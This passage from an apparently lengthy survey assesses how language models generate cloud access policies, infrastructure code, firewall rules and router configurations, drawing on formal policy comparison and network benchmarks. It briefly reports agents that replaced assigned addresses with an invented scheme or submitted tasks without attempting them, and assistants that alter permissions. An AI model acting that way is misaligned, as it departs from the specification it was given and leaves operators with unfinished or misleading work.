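The ratio of findings does not measure how the generated and human files compare in break-ins, or even in openings for attackers. Trivy and KICS rated about half of their findings in the generated files as low severity or informational, and 18% as high or critical. The free version of Checkov gives no severity ratings. Shaw does not compare severities between the generated and human files, so the extra findings in the generated files could be mainly missing logs and backups or mainly open ports.

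Sorting the findings by subject is no more helpful. Shaw's software placed 19% of them under networking or access management and 70% under "Other", and the labels are unreliable. *GenIaC SecBench* includes a sample from one file by Claude Opus 4.6, in which a default security group that fails to block traffic appears under "Other" and a firewall without deletion protection appears under "Networking". The sample also repeats the same warning about open remote-desktop access many times, so one insecure pattern can account for many findings.

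Many of the scanned files would never have reached a cloud account because they were invalid. Only 27% to 35% of the files from the larger commercial models met the formal requirements of their format. Unlike Vargas and colleagues, Shaw scanned the invalid files too, and found no relationship between how often a set-up produced valid files and how many findings its files had.

### How often people make these errors

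Verdet and colleagues give a better picture of ordinary human work. They ran Checkov on 812 public projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and excluded coursework, tutorials and deliberately insecure examples. They gathered the AWS projects in September and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so people wrote nearly all of that code. These are the percentages of checks that failed:

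| Type of check | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket administrator rights | 1.1% | 67.7% | 1.2% |
| Access policies and access lists | 17.4% | 21.3% | 27.6% |
| Services open to any address | 11.8% | 29.4% | 37.7% |
| Encryption of stored data | 74.1% | 88.3% | 86.2% |
| Logging and monitoring | 84.6% | 83.9% | 49.1% |

People were much better at restricting access than at setting up encryption and logging, but their access settings were still unreliable. On Google Cloud, more than a third of the checks for services open to any address failed. Some of the encryption failures are harmless, because Google encrypts stored data even if the file doesn't specify it.

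Human-written infrastructure code shares some faults with model-generated code. One is leaving the default security group unrestricted. In the human AWS projects, 437 of 440 default security groups failed the check for this, so a model that leaves the group unchanged is doing what people almost always do. By contrast, people had closed the SSH port to the internet in 95.7% of the cases checked on Azure.

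Overall, the human AWS files passed 76.5% of checks, almost the same as the 75.3% that Zhang and colleagues measured for templates by six older models. This similarity is hard to reconcile with a gap of three times or more, though it doesn't prove that people and models are equal, because the two studies used different rules and tasks. The human figure may also be higher than is typical, because Verdet and colleagues kept only projects with at least two stars from other users, and projects with more stars passed more checks.

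Estimates of how often people grant excessive administrator rights conflict sharply. A 2025 survey by Vo, Dao and Fukuda, cited by Alsaid and colleagues, found a flaw called "admin by default" in 84.5% of Terraform repositories. Verdet and colleagues report that about 1% of checks for a flaw of the same name failed, except on Azure. The Azure figure comes from 96 checks and reflects administrator accounts left enabled.

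The studies conflict partly because one counts repositories and the other counts checks, and a repository with many checks is counted as failing if it fails just one. This can't be the whole explanation. Verdet and colleagues recorded 113 failures across 401 AWS projects, so at most 28% of those projects could have had a failure.

The studies probably also mean different things by the term. In *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), it means making a default user an administrator, whereas most of the AWS checks look for policies that allow every action. In *GLITCH* (2022), Saavedra and Ferreira found the flaw in 0.2% to 5.7% of Ansible, Chef and Puppet scripts, depending on the collection and the detection tool. The best-supported figure for AWS is about 1%, but it covers only the most extreme policies. A policy that lists its actions individually can still allow several that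 the task doesn't need.

### What a fair comparison would need

The most important change would be to give people and models the same tasks. Shaw proposes this, along with a larger set of requests that describe only what the system should do. Researchers could then compare the answers to each request directly, without matching them by size. They could also count every opening in a file without dividing by its number of resources. A model that adds ten unneeded resources creates ten more things to secure, even if the number of openings per resource stays the same.

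A comparison should use engineers who write these configurations for a living, with their usual tools and a realistic deadline. Engineers and models should both be able to get missing facts on request, such as the administrator's address, and to correct a file that the platform rejects.

Graders would have to separate access settings from logging and backup settings, then test on a deployed copy whether each opening is reachable. There would also need to be more than one grader. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners whether sample requests posed a meaningful security decision, and their answers agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The graders would therefore need a written statement of the access each task requires before seeing the files.

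## Cloud access policies checked by formal comparison

A written statement of the access a task requires is most useful if software can compare it exactly with the generated file. Software can do this for cloud access policies because their rules are simple enough to translate into logic. The difficulty is obtaining such a statement.

### How a policy decides a request

A request to a cloud service has four parts: the user or program making it, the action, the resource, and circumstances such as the time or network address. AWS's default deny and its overriding Deny rules amount to a single condition. A policy allows a request *q* only if

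(some Allow rule matches *q*) and not (some Deny rule matches *q*)

The order of the rules makes no difference, unlike in a router's access control list.

Even a two-rule policy can be hard to read. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a musician who wants to publish some songs from a private store. One rule allows everyone to read every file. The other denies everyone access to every file except those matching `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` or `lyrics/A1/*.txt`. Together, the rules make only those songs and lyrics public, but someone who looked only at the Allow rule would think the whole store was public.

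### Comparing two policies

A logic solver treats each policy as a formula whose solutions are the requests that the policy allows. To compare policies P1 and P2, it searches for a request that satisfies "P1 and not P2", then for one that satisfies "P2 and not P1". There are four possible outcomes:

| Request in "P1 and not P2"? | Request in "P2 and not P1"? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The policies are equivalent |
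| Yes | No | P1 is more permissive |
| No | Yes | P1 is less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | The policies are incomparable |

If P1 is the generated policy and P2 the intended one, the first search checks for excess access (whether A lies inside N) and the second for missing access (whether N lies inside A).

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers give an example of a typical mistake. Someone asks for developers to have read access to project files, meaning `project-data/*`, and the model writes `project-*`. Suppose the store contains 80 files:

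| Folder | Files | Intended policy | Generated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `project-data/` | 40 | allows | allows |
| `project-payroll/` | 12 | denies | allows |
| `project-keys/` | 3 | denies | allows |
| `website/` | 25 | denies | denies |

The first search finds 15 files that the generated policy allows and the intended policy denies. The second search, for files that the intended policy allows and the generated policy denies, finds none, so the generated policy is more permissive. If the owner had also wanted developers to read `website/` and the model had left it out, the second search would find 25 files and the policies would be incomparable, but the generated policy would still allow the same 15 unintended files. An incomparable policy can therefore grant as much unintended access as a more permissive one.

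The solver covers every possible name, not just those of the 80 existing files. It therefore detects that the generated policy would expose `project-merger/` if someone created it next year, which a test on the existing files would miss. Some solvers can also count the requests that the two policies treat differently, up to a maximum name length, which helps separate small errors from large ones.

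### Early results with GPT-4

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 with this method, though the model was already old at the time. In their first experiment, they gave the model a list of specific requests to allow or deny, and it wrote a policy to match. Over 100 lists, the policies gave the correct result for an average of 83.82% of the requests.

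Each list had between 30 and 150 requests to allow but only 5 to 20 to deny. At the midpoints of those ranges, a policy that allowed everything would score about 88%. The average therefore gives almost no information about whether GPT-4's policies denied the requests they should have.

The other two experiments used the solver. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers took 40 policies that people had posted on AWS user forums, often because something was wrong with them, and wrote seven more. A software engineer described each policy in ordinary English, and GPT-4 generated a new policy from each description. Most of the generated policies were incomparable to the originals. When the researchers inspected the generated policies, they found them too broad, which they attribute to the imprecise descriptions.

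Their sample prompt suggests another possible cause. The English version asks for Alice to be able to read objects in "the public bucket", whose actual name is `public-bucket`. If GPT-4 had guessed `public`, the two policies would have had no requests in common, and the solver would have found them incomparable even though the rule was otherwise correct. In the third experiment, the engineer used a fixed syntax that included the name:

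`ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`

GPT-4 did much better with these descriptions, and its policies were more precise in most cases. Part of the improvement must come from information that the English descriptions left out.

### Policies rebuilt from an explanation

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers asked a model to explain a policy in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it. The same model, without access to its earlier work, then wrote a new policy from the explanation, and the solver compared the new policy with the original. They used nearly 600 AWS policies, of which 41 came from user forums and the rest were altered versions of those.

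Models that reason before answering reproduced an equivalent policy 86.4% to 93.7% of the time, except for a Claude reasoning model at 36.0%. Models that do not reason first did so 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, had the best result. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers attribute Claude's result to its architecture, but the experiment cannot establish that because it did not vary any model's architecture. It also does not distinguish a poor explanation from a poor reconstruction.

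A reviewer who read the model's explanations of the original and rebuilt policies could easily miss that the two policies allowed different requests. The researchers compared each pair of explanations using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The reasoning models, including Claude, scored between 90.7% and 96.0%.

The models also had to predict whether a policy would allow or deny particular requests. Each policy came with ten requests it would allow and ten it would deny, so guessing would be right half the time. The reasoning models were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time. Grok 3 again had the best score, but it was wrong on almost a third of the requests, even though it had rebuilt more than nine in ten policies.

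Rebuilding a policy from a thorough explanation is close to transcription, since the explanation lists every rule and name. Prediction requires working out how the rules combine, including which Deny overrides which Allow. An engineer who asks a model whether an outsider could read a file is asking for a prediction. The models in this study did little better than guessing, whereas a solver can answer the same question exactly. People are not reliable at this either, since many of the 41 participants in the researchers' user study misjudged what a policy allowed when they read its text.

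GPT-4 and Grok 3 are far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, so these rates have probably risen. The study also measures only whether a model can preserve a complete specification, which most people who ask a model for a policy don't have.

### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers argue that this is a basic limit on what models can offer. They call it the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox, and it runs roughly as follows:

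1. Proving that a policy is correct requires a complete and precise specification to compare it with.
2. An owner who has such a specification can compile it into a policy with an ordinary program, so a language model is unnecessary.
3. An owner who has only a description in ordinary language has nothing to compare the policy with, because the description is ambiguous or incomplete.
4. So nobody can prove a policy correct in the cases where a model is useful.

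They describe the two kinds of owner as opposite ends of a spectrum, and the argument is much weaker between them.

Premise 1 is true of complete correctness, but an owner can check part of a policy without specifying all of it. Suppose the owner of the 80 files states only that no developer may read `project-keys/`. The solver searches for a request that the generated policy allows and this statement forbids, and it finds the three key files. It does not report the 12 payroll files because the owner didn't think to mention them, and any deny-list has this weakness.

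An upper limit works better. If the owner states that the policy may allow nothing outside `project-data/`, the solver finds all 15 exposed files, as well as any similar folder that someone might add later. The limit is nearly the whole policy in such a small example, but for an application with a hundred rules, the owner could still write a short one, such as "only this application's own storage, and no changes to permissions". The check would prove that the policy stays within the limit, though not that the application needs everything inside it. AWS's Zelkova and other solver-based tools can already check this kind of property.

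Premise 2 fails when a complete specification exists but someone wants it in another form. A company may want to shorten a policy that has become unreadable, or move its rules to another provider. A model can then rewrite the existing policy, and a solver can check that the two versions are equivalent. PolicySummarizer, a tool by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, works in much this way. It computes an exact but unreadable pattern of the files that a policy allows, and a model simplifies the pattern. If the simplified pattern differs from the exact one by more than a set amount, the tool returns the exact one.

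Premise 3 is the strongest, because models lose details when they interpret ordinary language, and the result often looks correct. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave Claude (version unspecified) 372 short access requirements to translate into Rego, a widely used policy language. A single prompt produced a policy that passed every check for 15.3% of the requirements. A staged system that extracted the parts of each requirement, then checked and corrected the code, did so for 50.3%.

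Most of this difference comes from missing policies, which don't grant excess access. The single prompt produced a policy for only 77 of the requirements. On those 77, the success rates were 74.0% and 90.9%. The more worrying errors were in policies that compiled. Five of the 77 requirements limited people to items they owned, and the single prompt's policies omitted that condition for three of them. They also omitted the status condition for four of nine requirements that depended on an item's status, such as "pending". Another typical error is a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" that lets in every nurse.

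Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also count five of eight prohibitions as wrong because the policy denied everything by default but had no explicit Deny rule. Such a policy still blocks the request on its own, but if another policy allows the same action, only an explicit Deny would override that permission.

### Tests written by a second model

If the owner has no specification, another model can try to write tests from the same material used to write the policy. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 228 GitHub projects. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an access policy for each project from its code, comments and documentation. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 read the same material and wrote sample requests, each with the decision the policy should give.

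After automatic repair of rejected files, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. Their agreement with the tests depended on the policy language:

| Language | Agreement with the tests | Sampled tests that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2% to 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 82.0% to 86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 76.3% to 80.2% | 91.5% |

Mostofa and colleagues link the differences to complexity. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. Faulty tests explain some of the disagreement, but in Cedar and Rego, disagreement was considerably more common than faulty tests.

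Agreement between the tests and the policy is weaker evidence than a solver's proof of equivalence. The tests from either model exercised only 56% to 70% of the Cedar rules. The system also rechecked only the tests that disagreed with the policy and corrected them if the project's material supported the policy, which tends to raise agreement.

A more serious problem is that two models can misread the same material in the same way. In a photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let one named user view a particular album. Both policy-writing models instead let any logged-in user view it, including people the original excluded, and their policies passed every test from the second pair of models. Mostofa and colleagues consider this a sensible generalization, and it may well be, since the original looks like a demonstration, but only the owner can decide whether the wider access is right.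 A comparison with the developers' policy would have revealed the change.

Mostofa and colleagues had reason not to rely on the developers' policies, since between 40.6% and 55.7% of those policies, depending on the language, failed the language's validator. Some failures were superficial. In one popular monitoring project, adding a small missing configuration file made all four policy files valid.

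### Policies derived from program code

A program's code is also a kind of specification, because it shows which cloud services the program calls. AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot uses that information to write policies without a language model. AWS (2025) released it as open-source software that coding assistants such as Claude Code can run. *IAM Policy Autopilot*, by Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes the tool's three steps.

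First, the tool searches the source code for calls to AWS. It can't always identify the service from the call's name, because 1,257 of 14,283 operation names belong to more than one service. For example, Amazon's S3 storage and its MediaStore service both have an operation called PutObject, so in Python the tool checks whether the call includes a `Bucket` parameter, which only S3 accepts.

Next, the tool uses AWS's reference data to look up the permissions each call requires. Some calls trigger others. For example, saving a file to an encrypted bucket makes S3 request an encryption key on the program's behalf, and the program needs permission for that too, even though there is no reference to encryption in its code. The tool follows these links until it finds no new ones.

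Finally, it combines the permissions into a policy and records which line of code led to each one. The same code always produces the same policy, as long as AWS's reference data does not change.

Filieri and colleagues compared Autopilot with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten small applications, each in four programming languages. They ran every application on AWS with only the policy under test. They found the minimum policy by removing actions from a working one until removing any more would make the application fail. Autopilot's policies worked for nine of the ten applications. The other application needed a link between services that was missing from Autopilot's data. Amazon has since added the link.

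Claude's results depended on one sentence in the prompt. When the researchers asked only for a policy that would let the application run, 25% of its policies worked, mainly because it left placeholders such as `${BucketName}` for names it could not have known from the code it received. When they told it to use the wildcard `*` for anything it didn't know, 90% worked, but the wildcards made the policies apply to more resources than necessary.

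On these small applications, Claude's policies contained about 1.45 times the minimum number of actions on average. Autopilot's contained 2.2 to 4.4 times the minimum, depending on the programming language. The best possible selection of AWS's ready-made policies contained 51 times the minimum. Claude did this without being told to minimize access.

The researchers also tested a larger chatbot application whose developers had written policies for each of its parts. They swapped in new policies for 12 of those parts, one at a time, and checked whether each part still worked. The totals for Claude use the median of five attempts per part:

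| Source of the policies | Actions allowed, all 12 parts | Parts that worked in every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no advice on names | 420 | 1 |
| IAM Policy Autopilot | 586 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to use wildcards | 814 | 11 |
| The application's developers | 937 | (original policies) |

This is a rare direct comparison of a model and people, and the model's working policies allowed 13% fewer actions than the developers' policies. Three of the 12 parts account for most of Claude's total, because it sometimes allowed every action of a service with a wildcard, one of which covered 148 actions. For six of the other nine parts, its policies allowed fewer actions than Autopilot's. Filieri and colleagues say that Autopilot's policies have about 60% fewer permissions than the developers' policies, but the totals are 586 for Autopilot and 937 for the developers, a reduction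 of 37%.

The table counts only actions, so permission to read a single bucket counts the same as permission to read every bucket in the account. The developers had named specific resources, whereas Autopilot usually can't work out their names and writes a wildcard. Where Autopilot allows fewer actions on more resources, a solver would find the two policies incomparable, so the lower count doesn't show that Autopilot's policies are safer.

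Autopilot partly supports the paradox's second premise, since an ordinary program can do the work once the code exists. But the code may do more than its owner wanted. If a coding assistant adds an unnecessary call that deletes files, Autopilot will add permission to delete them. The assistant may also change the policy afterwards. AWS's *iam policy autopilot* warns that such changes, such as adding specific resource names, come from the assistant's interpretation and need review. They may well tighten the policy, but they lack the traceability that is the tool's main advantage.

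AWS has started to address the missing names. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (May 2026) announced that the tool generates less permissive policies for applications that use Terraform. Since August, it can also generate a policy for deploying the infrastructure itself, according to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026).

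### Excess permissions in developers' policies

Excess permissions like the chatbot's are common. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) used a similar kind of program analysis on 789 open-source AWS Lambda applications and found that 47.7% had permissions their code didn't need. Wildcards for actions appeared in 23.3% of the applications and wildcards for resources in 79.8%. Seven applications allowed every action on every resource in the account.

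Yeboah-Duako and Datta also report that 99.65% of all permissions granted were unnecessary. This figure is a poor guide to a typical application, because a single `*` counts as thousands of permissions. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Program analysis can miss some permissions that an application needs, so the true excess may be somewhat smaller.

As these results show, developers also use wildcards widely, and for much the same reason as the models: the policy works at once, without anyone having to look up names. However, the researchers collected the applications in October 2025, so language models may have written some of the policies.

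## Firewall rules, access lists and router configurations

Unlike AWS access policies, access control lists depend on the order of their rules. Routers and most firewalls check a list from the top, apply the first rule that matches the packet and ignore the rest. On Cisco routers, every list ends with an implicit rule that blocks any packet the earlier rules didn't match. A model can therefore write a correct rule but put it in the wrong place, and so allow the wrong connection or block the right one.

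### One rule in three positions

Suppose a company's router has this list:

1. Block all traffic from 10.0.5.66, a laptop in the engineering office that has a virus.
2. Permit everyone to reach the web server, 10.0.9.20, on port 443.
3. Block everything else.

An administrator asks a model to let engineering reach the build server on port 443. Engineering's machines have addresses from 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255, and the build server is 10.0.9.10, so the model writes:

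`permit tcp 10.0.5.0 0.0.0.255 host 10.0.9.10 eq 443`

This is a correct translation of the request, but its effect depends on where it goes:

| Position of the new rule | Other engineering machines | Infected laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Above rule 1 | can connect | can connect |
| Between rules 1 and 3 | can connect | cannot connect |
| Below rule 3 | cannot connect | cannot connect |

Engineers would soon complain about the lowest position but not the highest, which also lets in the infected laptop. The request doesn't establish which position is correct, though the middle one looks like the obvious choice. A technician may have cleaned the laptop that morning, and the administrator may have meant to include it.

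When the request is to block traffic, the risk is that the model places the new rule too low in the list. A rule that bars guests from a server has no effect if it comes after a rule that lets them in.

### GPT-4 with a verifier

Early research tested the more basic ability to write a working router configuration at all. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 two tasks. The first was to translate a Cisco router's configuration into the syntax of another manufacturer, Juniper. The second was to configure seven routers so that a customer could exchange traffic with several internet providers, but the providers could not reach each other through the network. GPT-4's drafts were promising but had gross errors in syntax, in the links between routers and in behavior, including some that the paper says would get an operator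 fired.

Their solution, Verified Prompt Programming, adds checking software between the model and the human. Batfish, a program that predicts a network's behavior from its configuration files, looks for syntax errors. Further checks compare the behavior with the original configuration or with a stated policy. A short script turns each error into a correction in English, and GPT-4 tries again. A person steps in only when the automatic corrections fail. The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, and the second task took about six automatic prompts for each human one. GPT-4's final configurations passed the checks in both tasks.

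These ratios come from one small example of each task. The researchers could not call GPT-4 from a program, so they pasted the automatic prompts into ChatGPT by hand. With automatic prompts alone, GPT-4 could fix six of the eight kinds of translation error. The other two affected the filters that decide which routes (directions for reaching other networks) a router accepts or passes on. In one, the Juniper version passed on routes that the original had held back. GPT-4 usually changed nothing until a person told it which condition to add.

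When the researchers stated the policy for the whole network and responded to errors with an example packet, GPT-4 kept switching between wrong strategies. It did better when they gave each router its own instructions, because they could then trace an error to a particular filter.

### Asking the user which rule should win

Even a user who describes the new rule perfectly can leave the specification incomplete, as the infected laptop shows. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* that this problem would remain even if models stopped making mistakes, because no model can know what the user intended but didn't specify.

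The problem arises only if rules overlap, meaning that the same packet matches more than one of them. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access lists from a major cloud provider's network and found overlapping rules in 69, of which 48 had more than 20 overlaps each. One list with over 100 overlapping pairs handled traffic entering from an outside network, so a misplaced rule there could let outsiders in.

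On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists contained overlapping rules with opposite actions. This figure includes allow-lists written in the usual way, with a narrow permission above a general block, where the author's intention is fairly clear. Without these, the share is about 18.6%. Most lists on both networks would therefore cause no difficulty, but the long ones that people find hardest to read often would.

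Their prototype, Clarify, separates writing a rule from placing it in the list. GPT-4 writes the new rule without seeing the existing list, and restates the request in a fixed format for the user to check. Batfish then checks that the rule matches this restatement. To place the rule, Clarify looks for a case where two possible positions would give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In the example above, the question would be whether 10.0.5.66 should be able to reach the build server on port 443. The user can answer without knowing the order of the list.

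The full method uses binary search to place the new rule among the existing rules that overlap it. It asks the user about the middle rule and discards half of the remaining positions after each answer, so seven questions would be enough for 100 overlapping rules. The search assumes that a suitable position exists. A user might want the new rule to override rule 3 but be overridden by rule 5, which is impossible because any position above rule 3 is also above rule 5.

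The prototype is much more limited than the method. It can place a rule only at the top or the bottom, so it could not choose the middle position in the laptop example. Mondal and colleagues tested it only on route maps (ordered lists for filtering and editing routes), not on access lists. GPT-4 wrote each rule correctly on the first try, and the 14 route maps required 17 questions. The researchers call the work "only a toy demonstration". The paper describes the problem well, but it doesn't show whether busy operators would answer the questions correctly.

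### Models that fill in a form

In two other systems from 2025, the model fills in a form, and an ordinary program turns it into the final rules.

*Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Xumi. Its form has fields for the source, destination, application, time and action. An operator might ask to block ChatGPT in the exam areas. A router can't interpret those names, so the prompt includes a table of the network's names and addresses. An operator approves the completed form or explains what is wrong with it.

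If a request leaves out a detail, Xumi enters "any" in that field. This is a reasonable default for the time of day. But if someone asks to let a contractor reach a server and doesn't mention a service, the same default would open every port unless the operator who approves the form catches it.

Xumi then looks for conflicts with existing rules. It first works out which traffic each existing rule really decides, since earlier rules may already have dealt with some of it. If R*ₖ* is everything that rule *k* matches, the traffic it decides is

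T*ₖ* = R*ₖ* − (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ T*ₖ*₋₁)

In the laptop example, rule 3 matches every packet but applies only to those that rules 1 and 2 don't match. Xumi reports a conflict if the new rule would reverse the decision for some of this traffic and that traffic passes through the router connection in question. Across the test networks, Xumi was 3.33 times as accurate as a method that ignored both rule order and routes.

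The operator then states in ordinary language which existing behavior to keep. Xumi puts the new rule at the top of the existing list, which Ding and colleagues describe as common practice, and adds exceptions above it to preserve that behavior. For the laptop, Xumi would add a line that blocks 10.0.5.66 from the build server and put the new permission directly below it. Exceptions also solve the problem of rules 3 and 5, because an exception can preserve the effect of one old rule while the new rule overrides another.

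One university operator, whose team has no such tool, said the team deploys new rules first and resolves conflicts when users report them. User reports are unlikely to reveal excess access.

Ding and colleagues tested the forms on three synthetic networks, each with 100 requests and 100 exceptions. These are GPT-4o's results before any human correction:

| Network | Routers | Forms filled in correctly |
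|---|---|---|
| Campus | 41 | 98.5% |
| Cloud | 171 | 90% |
| Very large | 1,026 | 36% |

Much of this accuracy comes from the prompt, which includes reasoning steps, worked examples and instructions for checking the answer. When the prompt contained only the task description, the form and the table of names, GPT-4o got 18% right on the cloud network. On the largest network, the table was too long to fit in a single prompt for GPT-4o.

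All the forms were correct after at most three rounds of human feedback, but that result depends on an operator who notices each error and can explain it. At 90% accuracy, about one form in ten contains an error that a hurried reviewer might miss.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o, often because it listed only some of the addresses that belong to a name. This mistake is more dangerous in a rule that blocks traffic, where it leaves the missing addresses unblocked, than in a rule that permits traffic, where it locks somebody out. Half of the original requests were blocks, but the accuracy figures do not separate blocks from permissions.

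Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025), in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*, built a similar system for firewalls from the company Palo Alto Networks. One model call matches the names in a request to known addresses and services, and another fills in the form. A program then produces the firewall's commands. Along the way, the system runs four checks:

| Check | What it looks for | Can it stop a rule? |
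|---|---|---|
| General check | Empty fields, invalid ports, duplicate labels | No |
| Palo Alto check | Unsupported settings, suspicious directions of traffic | No |
| Safety Gate | Permission from any source to any destination; missing zones, addresses or protocol | Yes |
| Batfish | Syntax errors, references to things that don't exist | No |

The Safety Gate blocks the most extreme over-permissive rule, but not the more typical kind. A rule that allows SSH logins to one server from any address, like the one in the earlier Terraform example, would pass because it specifies a destination.

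About 85% of the hand-made test requests produced exactly the expected form and commands. The test is strict, since an extra port or a missing address counts as a failure. However, it checks each answer on its own, not as part of a firewall with hundreds of older rules. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli did not use Batfish to check which machines can reach which others, and they leave that for future work.

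### Repairing a large network

Newer benchmarks test models on whole networks, where a change to one router can affect traffic many routers away. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) introduced one such benchmark, Cornetto, in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*. It contains 231 simulated networks with faults in them. The networks have 20 to 754 routers, and their configurations average about 16,000 lines.

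To make each test, the software generates a working network and records how traffic moves through it. It then introduces one to eight faults, such as a wrong network number or a deleted filter. The model receives a map, the configuration files and a list of what no longer works, and returns a diagnosis and a set of edits. Batfish calculates how the edited network would behave.

The fix score penalizes a model for breaking things that previously worked. Suppose the faults break 90 properties of the network, and the model restores 60 of them but breaks 10 others. The total is then 100, the fix score is 60% and the new breakage is 10%. These are the results for the five models with the highest fix scores:

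| Model | Networks fully repaired | Average fix score | Average new breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 47.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9% | 45.4% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.3% | 44.2% | 3.5% |

The other four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. None of the nine is among the strongest models of December 2026.

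Claude Opus 4.5 fully repaired almost as many networks as GPT-5.2 and caused less than half as much new breakage, but it left more of the original faults in place. Which model is preferable depends on the fault, because a fault that blocks traffic is inconvenient if left unrepaired, but a careless repair could open an unwanted path.

The models had only one attempt at each repair and could not test their edits. When a network had several faults, they often found some and stopped. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that a repair system should propose a change, verify it and try again. They tested the models without the tools an engineer would use, so an agent with those tools might do considerably better.

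### Agents in a running network

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does provide such tools. In this benchmark, an agent works on a small emulated network that runs real router software. It can read configurations, enter commands and run diagnostic tests such as checking a route. After at most 20 turns, hidden tests check the result. The benchmark has 480 tasks, built from 96 templates that each have five versions with different addresses and other details.

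Liu and colleagues tested four models, with and without extended reasoning, in 3,840 runs altogether:

| Model | Tasks passed without extended reasoning | Tasks passed with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

Extended reasoning helped every model except the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model sometimes issued several actions in one turn, which the system doesn't allow, and then submitted the task instead of correcting the mistake. In 7.9% of its runs with extended reasoning, it submitted without having tried to configure anything. This fault has little to do with knowledge of networks, and software around the model could probably prevent much of it.

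NetConfArena's networks are much smaller than Cornetto's, and its agents can see the results of their commands. DeepSeek's 85.2% on NetConfArena therefore doesn't show that its model is better than GPT-5.2, which scored 25.5% on Cornetto. The DeepSeek models used the feedback well, spending more than half of their actions on checks.

In one run, the agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own scheme. The resulting configuration was internally consistent but described a different network. An access list with invented addresses would similarly look reasonable but protect the wrong machines.

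### Requests that break a standing policy

A company may also have security policies that the person making a request doesn't know about. In *NetInspector*, Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026) tested whether models notice when a request conflicts with such a policy. For example, a policy might block the dormitories from a service, and somebody might ask to allow a particular computer to use it. The request conflicts with the policy if that computer is in a dormitory, even though neither one mentions the computer's location.

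Their benchmark has 2,224 synthetic cases, including 437 conflicts. About a third of the conflicts concern bandwidth or clashing schedules, and most of the rest concern access or the path that traffic takes. These are some of the results:

| Method | Conflicts missed | False alarms among safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, instructions only | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini, with similar examples | 58% | 6% |
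| GPT-4.1, with extra training on the task | 57% | 5% |
| Random forest, an older statistical method | 6% | 16% |

According to the paper's summary, models missed 35% to 48% of conflicts, but the detailed results range from 32% to 58%. Examples and extra training made the models less likely to raise false alarms but more likely to miss real conflicts, which is usually a bad tradeoff for a security check.

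The random forest did far better, but it relies on hand-picked features. Its F1 score fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 when the requests mentioned services that weren't in its training data.

Zhang, Hu and Gu then gave models tools for looking up group members, network paths, bandwidth and existing rules. With a simple prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had missed 172 of the 437 conflicts and raised 57 false alarms. With the tools, it missed 19 and raised 29 false alarms. GPT-5 mini's missed conflicts fell from 133 to 53. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 72 to 116, but its earlier warnings were of little use because 573 of them were false alarms.

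In an intermediate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the raw network data and reasoning instructions but no tools. It missed only 23 conflicts but raised 144 false alarms. Its main difficulty with the simple prompt was probably a lack of information, and the tools mostly helped it avoid false alarms.

Looking up facts does not resolve an ambiguous request. A tool can establish that the computer is in a dormitory, but only the policy's owner can decide whether to make an exception. A complete system would need to check facts this way and also ask questions, as Clarify does.

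### Connections that should fail

A firewall provides security by blocking connections, but the 2026 benchmarks give much less information about the connections it should block than about those it should allow.

Cornetto comes closest to measuring how often models open unwanted connections. The properties it records include isolation, meaning that traffic from a certain router cannot reach a certain range of addresses, so a repair that opens such a path counts as new breakage. But the properties don't include port numbers, so they can't represent a rule such as "web traffic only". The published breakage rates also combine lost connections with unwanted ones, so they don't show how often a model opened a connection that should have been blocked.

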